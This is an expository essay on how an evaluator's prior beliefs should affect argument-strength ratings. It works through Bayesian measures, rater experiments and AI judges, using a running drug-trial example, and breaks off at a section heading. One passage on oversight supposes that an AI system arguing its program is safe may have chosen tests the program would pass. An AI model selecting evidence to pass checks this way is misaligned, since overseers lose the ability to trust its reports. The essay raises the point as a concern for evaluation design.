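# When an Evaluator's Prior Beliefs Should Affect How Strong an Argument Is Rated

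## What is being rated, and where can a prior belief enter?

Argument evaluation is the task of judging how well a set of reasons supports a claim. Teachers do it when they mark essays, journal referees when they review papers, and jurors when they weigh a prosecution's case. Developers now also use language models to do it cheaply and in large volume. Evaluators usually have some prior opinion of an argument's conclusion, and in experiments people usually rate an argument higher when they already believe its conclusion. Under Bayesian theories of argument, which treat belief as probability and learning as the revision of probabilities, part of this influence is rational and part is distortion. Which part is rational depends on what the score is supposed to measure.

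Suppose two raters, Ada and Ben, score from 0 to 10 the strength of the argument "This drug is safe because clinical trials found no side effects." Ada has no particular view of the drug and puts the chance that it is safe at 50%. Ben has read about harm from chemically similar drugs and puts it at 10%. Ada gives the argument an 8 and Ben gives it a 3. We can't tell from the scores alone whether they disagree about the argument or only about the drug.

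### Four questions behind one word

Someone who asks how strong an argument is may want to know whether it is valid. An argument is deductively valid if its premises cannot be true while its conclusion is false (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Informal Logic*). The drug argument is invalid because a harmful drug can pass its trials. Ada and Ben should both reach this verdict, and neither needs an opinion about the drug to do so.

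Validity is a poor guide to most everyday arguments, however. Hahn (2020), in *Argument Quality in Real World Argumentation*, uses the drug argument as an example. Its logical form stays the same regardless of how many trials researchers ran or how carefully they ran them, but more trials and more careful ones make a stronger case for safety. An argument can also be valid without giving anyone a reason to change their mind, as with "God exists, because God exists."

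The second question is whether the premises are acceptable: in this case, whether the trials took place and found nothing. Many textbooks of informal logic, the study of arguments in ordinary language, require premises to be acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to warrant it. Acceptability here concerns only the credibility of the premises, so Ada and Ben could both be certain that the trials found nothing and still not know how much that matters.

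An argument's support is how far it should move belief in its conclusion. The usual Bayesian measure of support is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. (The next section compares rival measures.) Suppose someone argues that a drug is safe because trials reported no side effects. A safe drug would get this result 80% of the time, with false alarms in the other 20%, and an unsafe drug would get it 20% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 0.8/0.2 = 4. If nobody had run any trials, "no side effects found" would be equally probable whether or not the drug was safe, so the ratio would be 1 and the argument would provide no support.

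Finally, the rater might report how probable the conclusion is now, with the argument taken into account. That is the posterior, and it depends on the prior, the probability that the rater gave the claim beforehand. Bayes' rule connects the two. It is easiest to use in terms of odds, which are the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its negation. In the form given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003), with C for the claim and e for the evidence:

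posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

P(C|e) / P(¬C|e) = [P(C) / P(¬C)] × [P(e|C) / P(e|¬C)]

Ada's prior of 0.5 means odds of 1 to 1. Multiplying by 4 gives odds of 4 to 1, which is a probability of 4/5, or 0.8. Ben's prior of 0.1 means odds of 1 to 9. The same multiplication gives 4 to 9, a probability of about 0.31. Their scores of 8 and 3 are their posteriors on a ten-point scale. They agree completely on validity, the premises and support.

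More evidence would bring them closer. If three independent trials each had a ratio of 4, the ratios would multiply to 64, and Ada would end at about 0.98 and Ben at about 0.88. Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, cite this convergence as a reason not to fear that priors make argument evaluation arbitrary. They note one exception, which is that no amount of evidence can move a rater whose prior is exactly 0 or 1. They also accept that many everyday disputes lack enough shared evidence for convergence, so legitimate disagreement remains. A rating scheme has to work for raters like Ben, who can get a real reason to believe a claim from one good argument and still not be convinced.

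If a rubric (the written criteria and scale that an evaluator works from) includes the textbook criterion of sufficiency, ratings can depend on the evaluator's prior even though the rubric never mentions belief. Premises are usually considered sufficient when they give enough support to warrant accepting the conclusion. Suppose that accepting a claim means thinking it more likely true than false. Ada then needs a ratio above 1, and Ben needs one above 9. The trials are sufficient for Ada but not for Ben, although both judge the support to be the same.

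### Raters answer the question they are given

Raters may not agree on what "strong" means unless they are told. Experiments suggest that small changes in the question's wording can lead them to give quite different answers.

Heit and Rotello (2005), in *Are There Two Kinds of Reasoning?*, gave the same eight arguments to two groups of 40 undergraduates. One group judged whether the premises made the conclusion necessarily true and circled "valid" or "not valid". The other judged whether the premises made the conclusion plausible and circled "strong" or "not strong". The arguments had almost no content ("Jill does D and Jill does R", therefore "Jill does D"), so knowledge of the world could not help. Both groups accepted the valid arguments at similar rates, 89% and 93%, but participants called the invalid ones valid 22% of the time and strong 55% of the time. A second experiment, with arguments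 about categories such as birds and robins, produced nearly the same rates for invalid arguments, 24% and 57%.

Lassiter and Goodman (2012), in *How many kinds of reasoning?*, got a similar result by changing one word in the conclusion of each argument. In one example, the premises were that cows and seals have a certain enzyme, and the conclusion was that it is "plausible", or "necessary", that horses have it. The 485 participants accepted 41% of the invalid arguments with "necessary" and 82% of those with "plausible".

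Psychologists disagree about why wording changes the rating. Heit and Rotello found that participants who judged validity also separated good arguments from bad ones more sharply, and concluded that a stricter cut-off on a single scale of strength could not explain the difference. Lassiter and Goodman replied that one scale is enough if words such as "plausible" and "necessary" each change how strength translates into acceptance. On their fitted curves, an argument that half of participants accept with no such word in the conclusion is accepted by about 80% with "plausible" and 40% with "necessary". People writing instructions don't need to settle the dispute, because wording changes the rating on both accounts.

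When the arguments do have content, the wording of the question can also change whether people use their background beliefs. Rips (2001), in *Two Kinds of Reasoning*, found that people could rank two arguments in opposite orders depending on what they were asked. People asked about deductive correctness favoured arguments such as "Jill rolls in the mud and gets clean, therefore Jill rolls in the mud." People asked about inductive strength favoured arguments such as "Jill rolls in the mud, therefore Jill rolls in the mud and gets dirty." Heit and Rotello's natural reading is that people judging strength add a premise of their own, that mud makes people dirty. Nobody told them to add it, but leaving it out would have been a mistake when judging plausibility.

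### Five places where a belief can enter

"Prior belief" can refer to at least five kinds of belief that a rater brings to an argument. They can affect the rating at different points in the calculation.

| Belief about | Example | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| The conclusion | Ben thinks drugs of this family usually do harm. | The prior |
| The premises | Ben suspects that the trials did record side effects. | Whether the stated evidence counts as evidence |
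| The source | Ben trusts a hospital's summary more than an advertisement. | The likelihood ratio of the report |
| The link from premises to conclusion | Ben thinks the harm takes years to appear, and the trials lasted six months. | The likelihood ratio of the findings |
| How the argument was selected | Ben suspects that the maker ran ten trials and cited the cleanest. | The likelihood ratio of hearing this argument |

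Only a belief about the conclusion leaves the likelihood ratio unchanged. Hahn and Oaksford infer that two people with different priors can still agree on the relative strength of a set of reasons, and that if they disagree rationally, they must differ about the reasons themselves. If Ben's doubts are only about the drug, he should give the trials the same score for support as Ada does.

Beliefs about premises work differently, because they can make a valid argument useless to a particular listener. Hahn and Oaksford borrow an example from the philosopher Polycarp Ikuenobe: all killing of living human beings is bad, abortion is the killing of a living human being, and so abortion is bad. The argument is valid and may amount to a proof for someone who believes that a fetus is a living human being, but it proves nothing to someone who denies this. A rater who marks it down may be rejecting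 the second premise, but if the rubric has only one overall score, that will be recorded as a weak argument.

In ordinary life, the source of an argument often affects how much the argument is worth, although logic considers only statements and what follows from them. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, give the example of medical advice from a doctor and from an anonymous internet blog. In their model, the rater observes a report of the evidence, which depends on both whether the claim is true and whether the source is reliable. Both factors go into a new likelihood ratio. Suppose Ada hears of the trials from a press office that reports the findings faithfully half the time and announces a clean result regardless of the findings the other half. A clean announcement now has a probability of 0.9 if the drug is safe and 0.6 if it is not. The likelihood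 ratio drops from 4 to 1.5, so Ada ends at 0.6 instead of 0.8, even though the trials are the same.

Beliefs about a source can also mislead raters. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) reports that users' evaluations of language models followed their expectations more than the models' performance. To check the scores, the researchers used human raters who did not know which model had helped produce each piece of work or how the study had described the model to its user. This kind of blinding removes only one of the five points where a prior belief can enter.

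Arguments usually leave the link from premises to conclusion unstated, so a rater's beliefs about that link are hard to see. If the harm takes years to develop, an unsafe drug will pass a six-month trial about as often as a safe one, and the likelihood ratio falls to about 1. Ben might reach this view from general medical knowledge, without any opinion about this drug. A rater can also write the link into the argument as a premise: "If the drug were unsafe, these trials would have found side effects. They found none. So it is safe." The argument is now valid, and Ben's doubt about the link is now a doubt about a premise. Two raters with the same doubt could therefore record it under different rubric headings, depending on how much of the argument each filled in before scoring.

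Selection is perhaps the easiest of the five to overlook, because there may be no sign of it in the text of an argument. On the earlier figures, an unsafe drug passes any one trial 20% of the time. Suppose the maker ran ten independent trials, intending to cite a clean one. An unsafe drug has about an 89% chance of yielding at least one clean trial, and a safe drug is practically certain to. The statement "a trial found no side effects" may be true, but its likelihood ratio is now about 1.1. Ada, who would have moved from 0.5 to 0.8 on a single trial taken at face value, should move to about 0.53.

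People tend to hold these beliefs together. A person who distrusts a drug often distrusts its maker too, for good or bad reasons. So a low rating from Ben could reflect a sound objection to the length of the trials, a fair suspicion of the press office, or just a low opinion of the drug.

### Who does the rating now

Persuasion researchers commonly establish "argument quality" by asking a test group of ordinary participants which arguments seem strong. Hahn objects that this shows only what the group found convincing, not whether they were right to be convinced. The same objection applies when developers use paid crowd raters' judgments to evaluate AI systems.

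Much of that work has passed to AI judges, which are language models that score, compare or decide between texts, answers or arguments. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) describes their most common use, in which one model evaluates another's output against criteria such as correctness, relevance and coherence. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) extends the term to models that apply a rubric to text written by people. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) collected 541,000 judgments from 21 models and found that a judge can repeat its own verdicts consistently while strongly favouring whichever answer appears in a particular position.

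People and AI judges also both do a newer kind of work, the oversight task, in which they check the output of an AI system that often knows more than they do. The system might submit a program and argue that the program is safe because tests found no faults. This argument has the same form as the one about the drug. The checker may have a prior belief about the program, doubt that the tests could catch the relevant faults, or wonder whether the system chose tests that the program would pass.

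Vague instructions do more damage here than in a seminar, because someone will later treat the scores as measurements. Developers usually validate an AI judge by collecting several human ratings of each item, merging them into one "correct" label and counting how often the judge agrees. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines items that have more than one defensible rating, either because the criteria are ambiguous or because raters disagree on principle. In a test with five commercial models rating the toxicity of text, the usual procedure picked a judge that performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed for the ambiguity. Part of the problem was that a rater who finds both "yes" and "no" reasonable has to pick one, and people and models do not resolve such cases in the same way. Merging Ada's 8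 and Ben's 3 into a label of 5.5 would be a similar mistake, since 5.5 is neither rater's posterior and does not measure the support that they agree the argument provides.

A more capable judge does not necessarily help. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a study of cooperating AI agents that was meant to count the falsehoods each agent asserted. But the judge was asked to flag any statement incompatible with the facts, so an agent that reported a colleague's mistake was blamed for it. When the researchers scored the labels of three capable judges in the original way, the same error appeared, because the judges had been asked the wrong question.

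*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) proposes a test that would catch some of these failures. A valid judge should keep its verdict when an edit leaves the thing being measured intact, and change it when a small edit alters that thing. Judges that did well on the first requirement averaged 0.945 on it and only 0.319 on the second. Applying the test to arguments requires choosing which of the four questions the score answers, and many rubrics never make that choice. Cutting fifty trials to one should lower a score for support and leave a score for validity unchanged. Swapping a conclusion the judge believes for one it doubts, with the likelihood ratio held fixed, should lower a score for the posterior and leave a score for support unchanged. Until the rubric specifies the question, nobody can say whether a judge that reacts to the swap has passed or failed.

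## Can the strength of an argument be measured apart from the prior?

A rubric that asks for support still leaves a choice open, because there are several ways to measure how far an argument should move belief. Philosophers of science have long debated these measures under the heading of "confirmation", their word for the support that evidence gives a hypothesis. With C for the claim and e for the evidence, the main candidates are:

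- the posterior, P(C|e)
- the difference between posterior and prior, P(C|e) − P(C)
- the ratio of posterior to prior, P(C|e) / P(C)
- the likelihood ratio, P(e|C) / P(e|¬C)

Only the likelihood ratio has no term for the prior. The other measures all contain the posterior, so they depend on the prior. Suppose a third rater, Cleo, joins Ada and Ben. Cleo has prescribed similar drugs for years and puts the chance that this one is safe at 90%. All three learn of the same clean trials, which have a likelihood ratio of 4.

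| Rater | Prior | Posterior | Difference | Posterior ÷ prior | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 3.1 | 4 |
| Ada | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Cleo | 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.07 | 1.1 | 4 |

Cleo gains least because her belief was already high. The gain is largest for a rater who starts at one third and ends at two thirds. So if a rubric includes the question "How far did this argument change your mind?", Cleo should give a lower score than Ada. This reverses the usual pattern, in which belief in the conclusion raises the score.

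A worse defect of the posterior as a measure of support is that it can be high even when the evidence counts against the conclusion. Suppose the trials had found side effects. A safe drug gets that result 20% of the time and an unsafe one 80%, so Cleo's probability that the drug is safe should fall from 0.90 to 0.69. If she scores by her posterior, she gives the argument "This drug is safe because the trials found side effects" about 7 out of 10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on confirmation gives a similar case, in which a forensic psychiatrist takes a child's report of abuse as confirming a father's guilt, and would have taken the lack of a report as confirming it too. If suspicion was high to begin with, guilt could be probable either way, but both outcomes cannot support it, because if a report raises the probability of guilt, the lack of one must lower it.

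### One claim or several

A single rater who compares arguments for one claim doesn't need to choose a measure. With the prior fixed, a higher likelihood ratio always means a higher posterior and a bigger gain, so all four measures rank the arguments in the same order. Hahn therefore ranks arguments for the same claim by how much they should change belief. She adds that comparing strength across claims requires a measure that factors out the prior.

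Without one, the ranking can depend heavily on the measure. Crupi, Tentori and Gonzalez (2007), in *On Bayesian Measures of Evidential Support*, collected eight measures from the literature and constructed four arguments, each for a different claim, that come out in eight different orders. The four measures above also produce four different orders when applied to their figures:

| Argument | Prior | Posterior | Difference | Posterior ÷ prior | Likelihood ratio |
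|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 16 | 23 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.28 | 1.4 | 21 |

Argument 1 turns a barely credible claim into a serious possibility. It ranks last by posterior but first by likelihood ratio. Argument 4 makes a probable claim nearly certain, and ranks first by posterior but last by the ratio of posterior to prior. A teacher who marks essays on different topics also compares arguments for different claims, as does an AI judge that scores answers to different questions. Their rankings will depend on which measure they use, even if they get every probability right.

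### The dispute over measures

Each measure of change has a principle in its favour, and the principles conflict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, modularity singles out the likelihood ratio. This principle requires that if two pieces of evidence are independent of each other once we know whether the claim is true, the support from one should not depend on whether we have already heard the other. Three such trials, each with a ratio of 4, take Ada from 0.50 to 0.80, then 0.94, then 0.98. Measured by gain, the first trial she hears about scores 0.30 and the last only 0.04, so she would have scored them differently in another order. Their likelihood ratios are 4 in any order, which is useful for anyone who has to score the arguments in an essay one at a time.

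Both the difference and the ratio of posterior to prior can give a conclusive argument a lower score than an inconclusive one. A proof that the drug is safe would take Cleo from 0.9 to 1, a gain of 0.1 and a ratio of 1.1. By either measure, the proof would be weaker than the fallible trials were for Ben. Crupi and colleagues require that an argument whose premises entail its conclusion outscore any argument whose premises do not. Of their eight measures, only a rescaled version of the likelihood ratio met this requirement.

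They then proposed a ninth measure, Z, which also meets it. When evidence raises the probability of a claim, Z is the gain divided by the largest gain possible:

Z = [P(C|e) − P(C)] / [1 − P(C)]

When evidence lowers the probability, the divisor is P(C) instead. Crupi and colleagues prefer Z to the likelihood ratio because Z extends the symmetries of deductive logic to uncertain evidence. If a playing card is an ace, it cannot be a face card, and vice versa, so each fact refutes the other equally. Suppose that one machine detects aces and another detects face cards, and each is right 95% of the time. A report of "ace" from one machine makes a report of "face card" from the other less likely, and vice versa. Crupi and colleagues see no reason why the evidence should be stronger in one direction. Z has the same value in both directions, but the likelihood ratio is about 0.46 in one and 0.50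 in the other.

Using Z would bring the prior back into the score. For the clean trials, Z is 0.23 for Ben, 0.60 for Ada and 0.73 for Cleo. Anyone who thinks Z is the right measure of support must accept that raters who agree completely about the trials should still score them differently.

Philosophers have not settled which measure is best. Branden Fitelson, who favours the likelihood ratio, showed in 1999 that several well-known arguments about scientific evidence work on some measures and fail on others. Crupi and Tentori defend Z, and Franz Huber defends the difference. Alan Hájek and James Joyce suggest that the measures may capture "distinct, complementary notions of evidential support". In forensic science, *The Bayes’ factor* (Taroni, Garbolino and colleagues, 2021) argues for the likelihood ratio. Whatever the outcome of this debate, the likelihood ratio has a practical advantage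 for rating arguments, because it is the only measure compared here on which Ada, Ben and Cleo can all give the same score.

Some evidence suggests that people can judge support separately from the posterior. Crupi and colleagues analysed an experiment in which researchers secretly picked one of two urns at random for each of 26 participants. Urn A held 30 black balls and 10 white, and urn B held 15 black and 25 white. Participants saw the results of ten draws without replacement and judged how strongly each draw counted for or against each urn. (A black ball on the first draw has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of A.) Their judgments had an average correlation of about 0.75 with both Z and the likelihood-ratio measure, but only about 0.5 with the posterior. Z did slightly better, but the difference was too small to settle which measure people follow. The task was also easy in that the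 contents of the urns fixed the likelihoods and participants had no reason to care which urn had been picked.

### What "false" covers

The likelihood ratio contains no prior for the claim, but it still depends on background beliefs. The difficulty lies in its denominator, the probability of the evidence if the claim is false. Hahn considers it a strength of the Bayesian approach that raters have to ask how the evidence could have come about in that case. But a claim can often be false in several ways. If A₁ and A₂ are the ways in which it could be false, the denominator is a weighted average:

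P(e|¬C) = P(e|A₁) × P(A₁|¬C) + P(e|A₂) × P(A₂|¬C)

The weights, P(A₁|¬C) and P(A₂|¬C), are the rater's relative priors for the alternatives, or how probable each would be if the claim were false.

Suppose a safe drug passes a six-month trial 80% of the time. An unsafe drug passes only 10% of the time if it does its harm quickly, but 80% of the time if it does its harm slowly. Ada and a colleague both think the drug has a 50% chance of being safe. Ada thinks that if the drug is unsafe, there is a 90% chance that the harm is quick. For her, an unsafe drug passes with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.17, so the likelihood ratio for a pass is 0.8/0.17, or about 4.7. Her colleague puts the chance of quick harm at 10%, which gives a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.73 and a ratio of about 1.1. After the drug passes one trial, Ada's probability that it is safe rises to 0.82 and her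 colleague's to 0.52, although they had the same prior and accept the same facts about how trials work.

Ada's weights should also change as results come in. One clean trial makes quick harm less likely, so its share of the "unsafe" cases falls from 90% to 53%. A second clean trial then has a ratio of only 1.9, and a third 1.1. Together the three ratios multiply to 9.8, whereas three ratios of 4.7 would multiply to 104. More trials of the same length could never take the total above 10, because slow harm doesn't show up in trials that short. This is consistent with modularity because the trials are not independent given that the drug is unsafe. A clean first trial makes slow harm more likely, and so makes a clean second trial more likely.

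A rater with no view about the alternatives can't avoid the problem by weighting them equally, because the result depends on how the rater divides them. Hahn and Oaksford illustrate this with an urn that holds white and coloured balls in unknown proportions, where half the coloured balls are red and half are blue. Equal weights make the chance of drawing white 1/2 if the options are "white" and "coloured", but 1/3 if they are "white", "red" and "blue". In the drug case, equal weights for quick and slow harm give a ratio of 1.8, but the ratio falls to 1.4 if the rater splits slow harm into slow damage to the heart and slow damage to the liver and weights all three options equally. Hahn and Oaksford answer that nobody can rationally be neutral about everything at once, because a view about one way of dividing the possibilities commits a person to views about others.

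Raters can avoid much of this by naming the alternative. A clean trial has a ratio of 8 for "safe" against "harms quickly" and a ratio of 1 for "safe" against "harms slowly". Ada and her colleague can agree on both ratios and disagree only about which kind of harm is more likely. A single overall ratio would not show this.

### Premises that are themselves doubtful

So far the raters have been certain that the trials found nothing. When they are not, the standard Bayesian method is Jeffrey's rule, which comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. If something changes a rater's probability for the premise e to a new value P′(e), the new probability of the claim is:

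P′(C) = P(C|e) × P′(e) + P(C|¬e) × P′(¬e)

The rule averages what the rater would believe if the premise were true and if it were false, weighting each belief by the new probability of that case. It assumes that the experience changes only the rater's confidence in the premise, not how much the premise would matter if it were true.

Ada gives the drug a 0.8 probability of being safe if the trials were clean and 0.2 if they were not. She starts out 50% confident that they were clean, so her overall probability that the drug is safe is 0.5. If she becomes 90% confident that they were clean, that probability should rise to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If nothing changes her confidence in the trials, it stays at 0.5. The rule also explains why the argument "God exists, because God exists" persuades nobody, since it gives listeners no new reason to believe its premise.

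When a premise is doubtful, a rater's prior for the conclusion can affect how acceptable they find the premise. Ada initially gave clean trials a probability of 0.5, but Ben, who thinks the drug is probably harmful, gave them 0.26. Suppose they both read a press release that is nine times as likely to appear if the trials were clean as if they were not. Ada's confidence that the trials were clean should rise to 0.90, but Ben's should rise only to 0.76. Their probabilities that the drug is safe end at 0.74 and 0.24, and both have multiplied their odds by 2.8. If Ben had copied Ada's 0.90 for the premise, he would have multiplied his odds by 3.5. Raters who want to agree on support therefore need to agree on how strongly the press release favours the premise, but they need not be equally confident in the premise afterwards.

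Jeffrey's rule can go wrong when the doubtful premise is an "if ... then" statement, such as "If the drug were unsafe, these trials would have found side effects." Eva and Hartmann (2018), in *Bayesian Argumentation and the Value of Logical Validity*, give an example about gold buried in one of four equally likely regions (north-west, north-east, south-west or south-east). A listener already thinks that if the gold is in the west, there is a 1/2 chance that it is in the south-west, so being told this gives the listener no new information. But if the listener reads the conditional as "either the gold is not in the west or it is in the south-west", its initial probability is 3/4, and using Jeffrey's rule to lower that to 1/2 doubles the probability of the north-west from 1/4 to 1/2.

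Eva and Hartmann propose treating such a premise as information about a conditional probability. The listener should adopt the beliefs that fit this information and differ least from their old ones, which in this case means changing nothing. Someone applying this to the drug argument would ask how often an unsafe drug would pass these trials, instead of whether the "if ... then" premise is true.

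### Is argument quality then relative to the rater?

If every probability in these calculations is somebody's degree of belief, an argument's quality may seem to be just a fact about the person rating it. The likelihood ratio removes the prior for the claim but not the rater's other beliefs, so a determined sceptic could keep the ratio close to 1 by putting nearly all the weight on alternatives that predict the same evidence. The argumentation theorist Robert Ennis objects that subjective probabilities "wipe out" disagreement, since two people can simply agree that their personal views differ. Hahn and Oaksford reply that people can still want to change each other's degrees of belief, which gives them something to argue about.

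One answer to the charge of relativism is that degrees of belief must be coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability. Hahn and Oaksford give the example of a fight in which either A hit B or B hit A, but not both. If someone gives the first possibility a probability of 0.6 and the second 0.5, they should consider $6 a fair price for a bet that pays $10 if A did the hitting, and $5 a fair price for one that pays $10 if B did. Together the bets cost $11 and pay exactly $10 whatever happened. Philosophers call such a guaranteed loss a Dutch book.

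Accuracy gives even people who never bet a reason to be coherent. Hahn cites results based on the Brier score, a measure of error that squares the difference between each probability and the truth (1 if the statement is true, 0 if it is false). Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.6 that A hit B and 0.5 that B hit A. If A hit B, the total error is 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.41, while the coherent probabilities 0.55 and 0.45 have a total error of 0.405. If B hit A, the errors are 0.61 and 0.605, so the coherent probabilities are closer to the truth in either case. More generally, Hahn reports that people who want to minimise this kind of error should have coherent probabilities and update them by Bayes' rule.

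Neither argument applies to a rater whose beliefs are coherent but bizarre. Hahn accepts this and points out that logic has the same limitation, because it can show what follows from premises but not whether they are true. Some Bayesians want stricter rules that would allow few rational priors, or even just one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers consider the difficulties of deriving such a prior from logic alone insurmountable.

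The third reply is that raters can share evidence and agree on what it is worth. *Qualitative Robust Bayesianism and the Likelihood Principle* (Mayo-Wilson and Saraf, 2020) starts from the point that likelihoods determine when all Bayesians, whatever their priors, will treat two pieces of evidence as equivalent. It extends this to people who can make only comparative judgments, such as that a result is more likely under one hypothesis than another. So raters do not need precise numbers to agree. Hahn and Oaksford make a similar point against critics who find numerical probabilities too exact for everyday argument. A rater could use just five values, from 0.1 for "very unlikely" to 0.9 for "almost certain", and check whether a finer scale would change the result.

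Shared evidence brings raters closer to agreement only if it can distinguish between the possibilities they disagree about. Six-month trials do not detect slow harm, so however many clean ones Ada and her colleague see, Ada's probability can never rise above 0.91 and her colleague's can never rise above 0.53. A trial that ran for several years could bring them much closer.

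## What do the informal fallacies show about background belief?

The likelihood ratio leaves out a rater's prior for the claim, but it depends on many of the rater's other beliefs, as the informal fallacies show. These are patterns of argument, such as attacking the speaker or appealing to popular opinion, that textbooks warn against even though formal logic can't explain what is wrong with them. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in an essay excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Fallacy Fallacy* (2026), recalls that they seemed ideal for teaching because they come in tidy lists and look easy to apply. Boudry taught the standard list and came to doubt its value.

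A rater who works from a list of fallacies can deduct marks for matching a pattern without having any opinion about the subject. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, argued that the textbook examples of this fallacy are merely weak, and that some arguments of the same form are legitimate. Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, claimed more generally that the fallacies are forms of argument whose strength varies with their content. If that is right, grading one of these arguments requires some belief about its subject, and the belief required differs from one fallacy to another.

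### Arguments from ignorance

An argument from ignorance supports a claim by pointing to a lack of evidence against it. The usual example is "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proved that they don't." Ada and Ben's drug argument also relies on a lack of contrary evidence, yet regulators approve medicines partly on such grounds.

To see the difference, let T stand for "the drug is toxic" and e for "the trial finds a toxic effect". A trial's sensitivity, P(e|T), is how often it detects harm from a toxic drug. Its selectivity, P(¬e|¬T), is how often it clears a safe one. After a clean trial, the probability that the drug is safe is

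P(¬T|¬e) = P(¬e|¬T) × P(¬T) / [P(¬e|¬T) × P(¬T) + P(¬e|T) × P(T)]

Suppose a weak trial follows ten patients for a week and detects harm from a toxic drug 10% of the time, while a good trial detects it 80% of the time. Both raise a false alarm about a safe drug 5% of the time. A clean result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.90 from the weak trial and 0.95/0.20 from the good one.

| Clean results from | Likelihood ratio | Ada (prior 0.5) | Ben (prior 0.1) |
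|---|---|---|---|
| One weak trial | 1.06 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| One good trial | 4.75 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Fifty good trials, fully independent | more than 10³³ | almost 1 | almost 1 |
| Fifty good trials with a shared blind spot | 20 | 0.95 | 0.69 |

The figure for fully independent trials is not believable, since real trials tend to miss the same things. The last row assumes that 5% of toxic drugs do a kind of harm that no trial of this design could detect. As with the six-month trials that miss slow harm, this caps the ratio, here at 1/0.05, or 20. Even so, the fifty good trials make a far stronger argument than the single weak one, although both are worded "no side effects were found."

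The ghost argument is weak because we would expect to have no proof against ghosts whether or not they exist. If ghosts exist, nobody can have proved that they don't. If they don't exist, a proof would still be very hard to produce, because we have no test that would reliably detect a ghost. If the chance that someone would have produced one in that case is 1%, the likelihood ratio is 1/0.99, or about 1.01. Hahn and Oaksford also attribute the argument's weakness to most people's low prior for ghosts. A low prior affects the posterior, which the formula above calculates, but not the support the argument provides.

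The same reasoning explains why a positive result is usually stronger evidence than a negative one. In the good trial, a toxic effect favours "toxic" by a ratio of 0.80/0.05 = 16, whereas a clean result favours "safe" by a ratio of only 4.75. When the two hypotheses start out equally likely, the positive argument is stronger if selectivity is higher than sensitivity and the test does better than chance. Oaksford and Hahn argued that many clinical and psychological tests meet this condition.

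Their 2004 experiment asked people to judge arguments in short dialogues on two topics. The researchers varied whether the evidence was positive or negative, whether it came from one study or fifty, and how strongly a character in the dialogue already believed the conclusion. All three affected the ratings as the Bayesian account predicts.

Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir repeated the test with 73 students and staff at Cardiff University in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (2005; results also presented in Hahn and Oaksford, 2007). In one of the four topics, Brenda tries to convince Adam that privatising public transport is beneficial. At the start, Adam is either "fairly convinced" or "sort of" believes it. Brenda cites either members of a research body or passers-by interviewed on television. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how convinced Adam should now be. Across the topics,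 ratings averaged 5.58 with the better source and 3.21 with the worse. They averaged 4.53 for positive arguments and 4.27 for negative ones, and 4.47 for the more convinced listener and 4.32 for the less convinced one. All three differences were statistically significant.

The effect of the prior was tiny, however, and the ratings are hard to interpret as posteriors. Adam already leans towards the claim, and weak support should not make him less convinced, yet the average rating with the poor source was only 3.21. Participants may have graded Brenda's argument instead of Adam's belief, or replaced his confidence with their own doubts. Because the prior in these dialogues was Adam's, the experiments show that people make some allowance for what a listener already believes, but not how raters use their own beliefs.

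Some arguments from ignorance depend on how complete a record is. If a railway timetable doesn't list Hatfield, we can safely infer that the train doesn't stop there, because a timetable is supposed to list every stop. Philosophers call this completeness epistemic closure, and it comes in degrees. Hahn and colleagues imagine asking the organiser of a staff picnic whether Smith is coming and hearing that "Smith hasn't said that he's not coming". We learn nothing from this if nobody has replied to the invitation yet, but if everyone has replied, we can infer that Smith is coming.

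The remark about Smith has the same form as the argument for ghosts, and people do not reject that form outright. In a second experiment, 72 undergraduates rated arguments based on a library catalogue, a timetable, a newspaper archive and a set of hospital notes. Arguments of the ghost form averaged 3.36 out of 10, but in the library case they averaged 6.16. That was higher than the 4.0 average for the more ordinary inference from "the catalogue doesn't list it" to "it isn't there".

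What a reference leaves out can even make its praise count against the applicant. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, gave 95 undergraduates an application from James, who wanted to study mathematics at university. When his mathematics teacher wrote only that James was punctual and tried to look smart, participants became less inclined to admit him. The same words had no reliable effect when they came from a tutor who met him once a term, and they helped him slightly when they followed a glowing account of his mathematical ability.

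The Bayesian explanation is that the teacher's silence is itself evidence. If a teacher would fail to mention ability for 10% of gifted pupils and 60% of weak ones, silence has a likelihood ratio of 1/6 for "gifted". The researchers asked participants to estimate these probabilities and used the estimates to predict each person's final rating. Among those who saw only the faint praise, predictions and ratings correlated at 0.43, so the predictions accounted for about 18% of the variation between individuals.

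To grade an argument from ignorance, a rater has to use a belief about how likely the search was to find something, or the source to mention it, if it existed. If a rubric limits raters to the argument's wording, they can't use this belief. They would have to give the week-long trial the same score as a good one and read the teacher's letter as mild praise.

### Circular arguments

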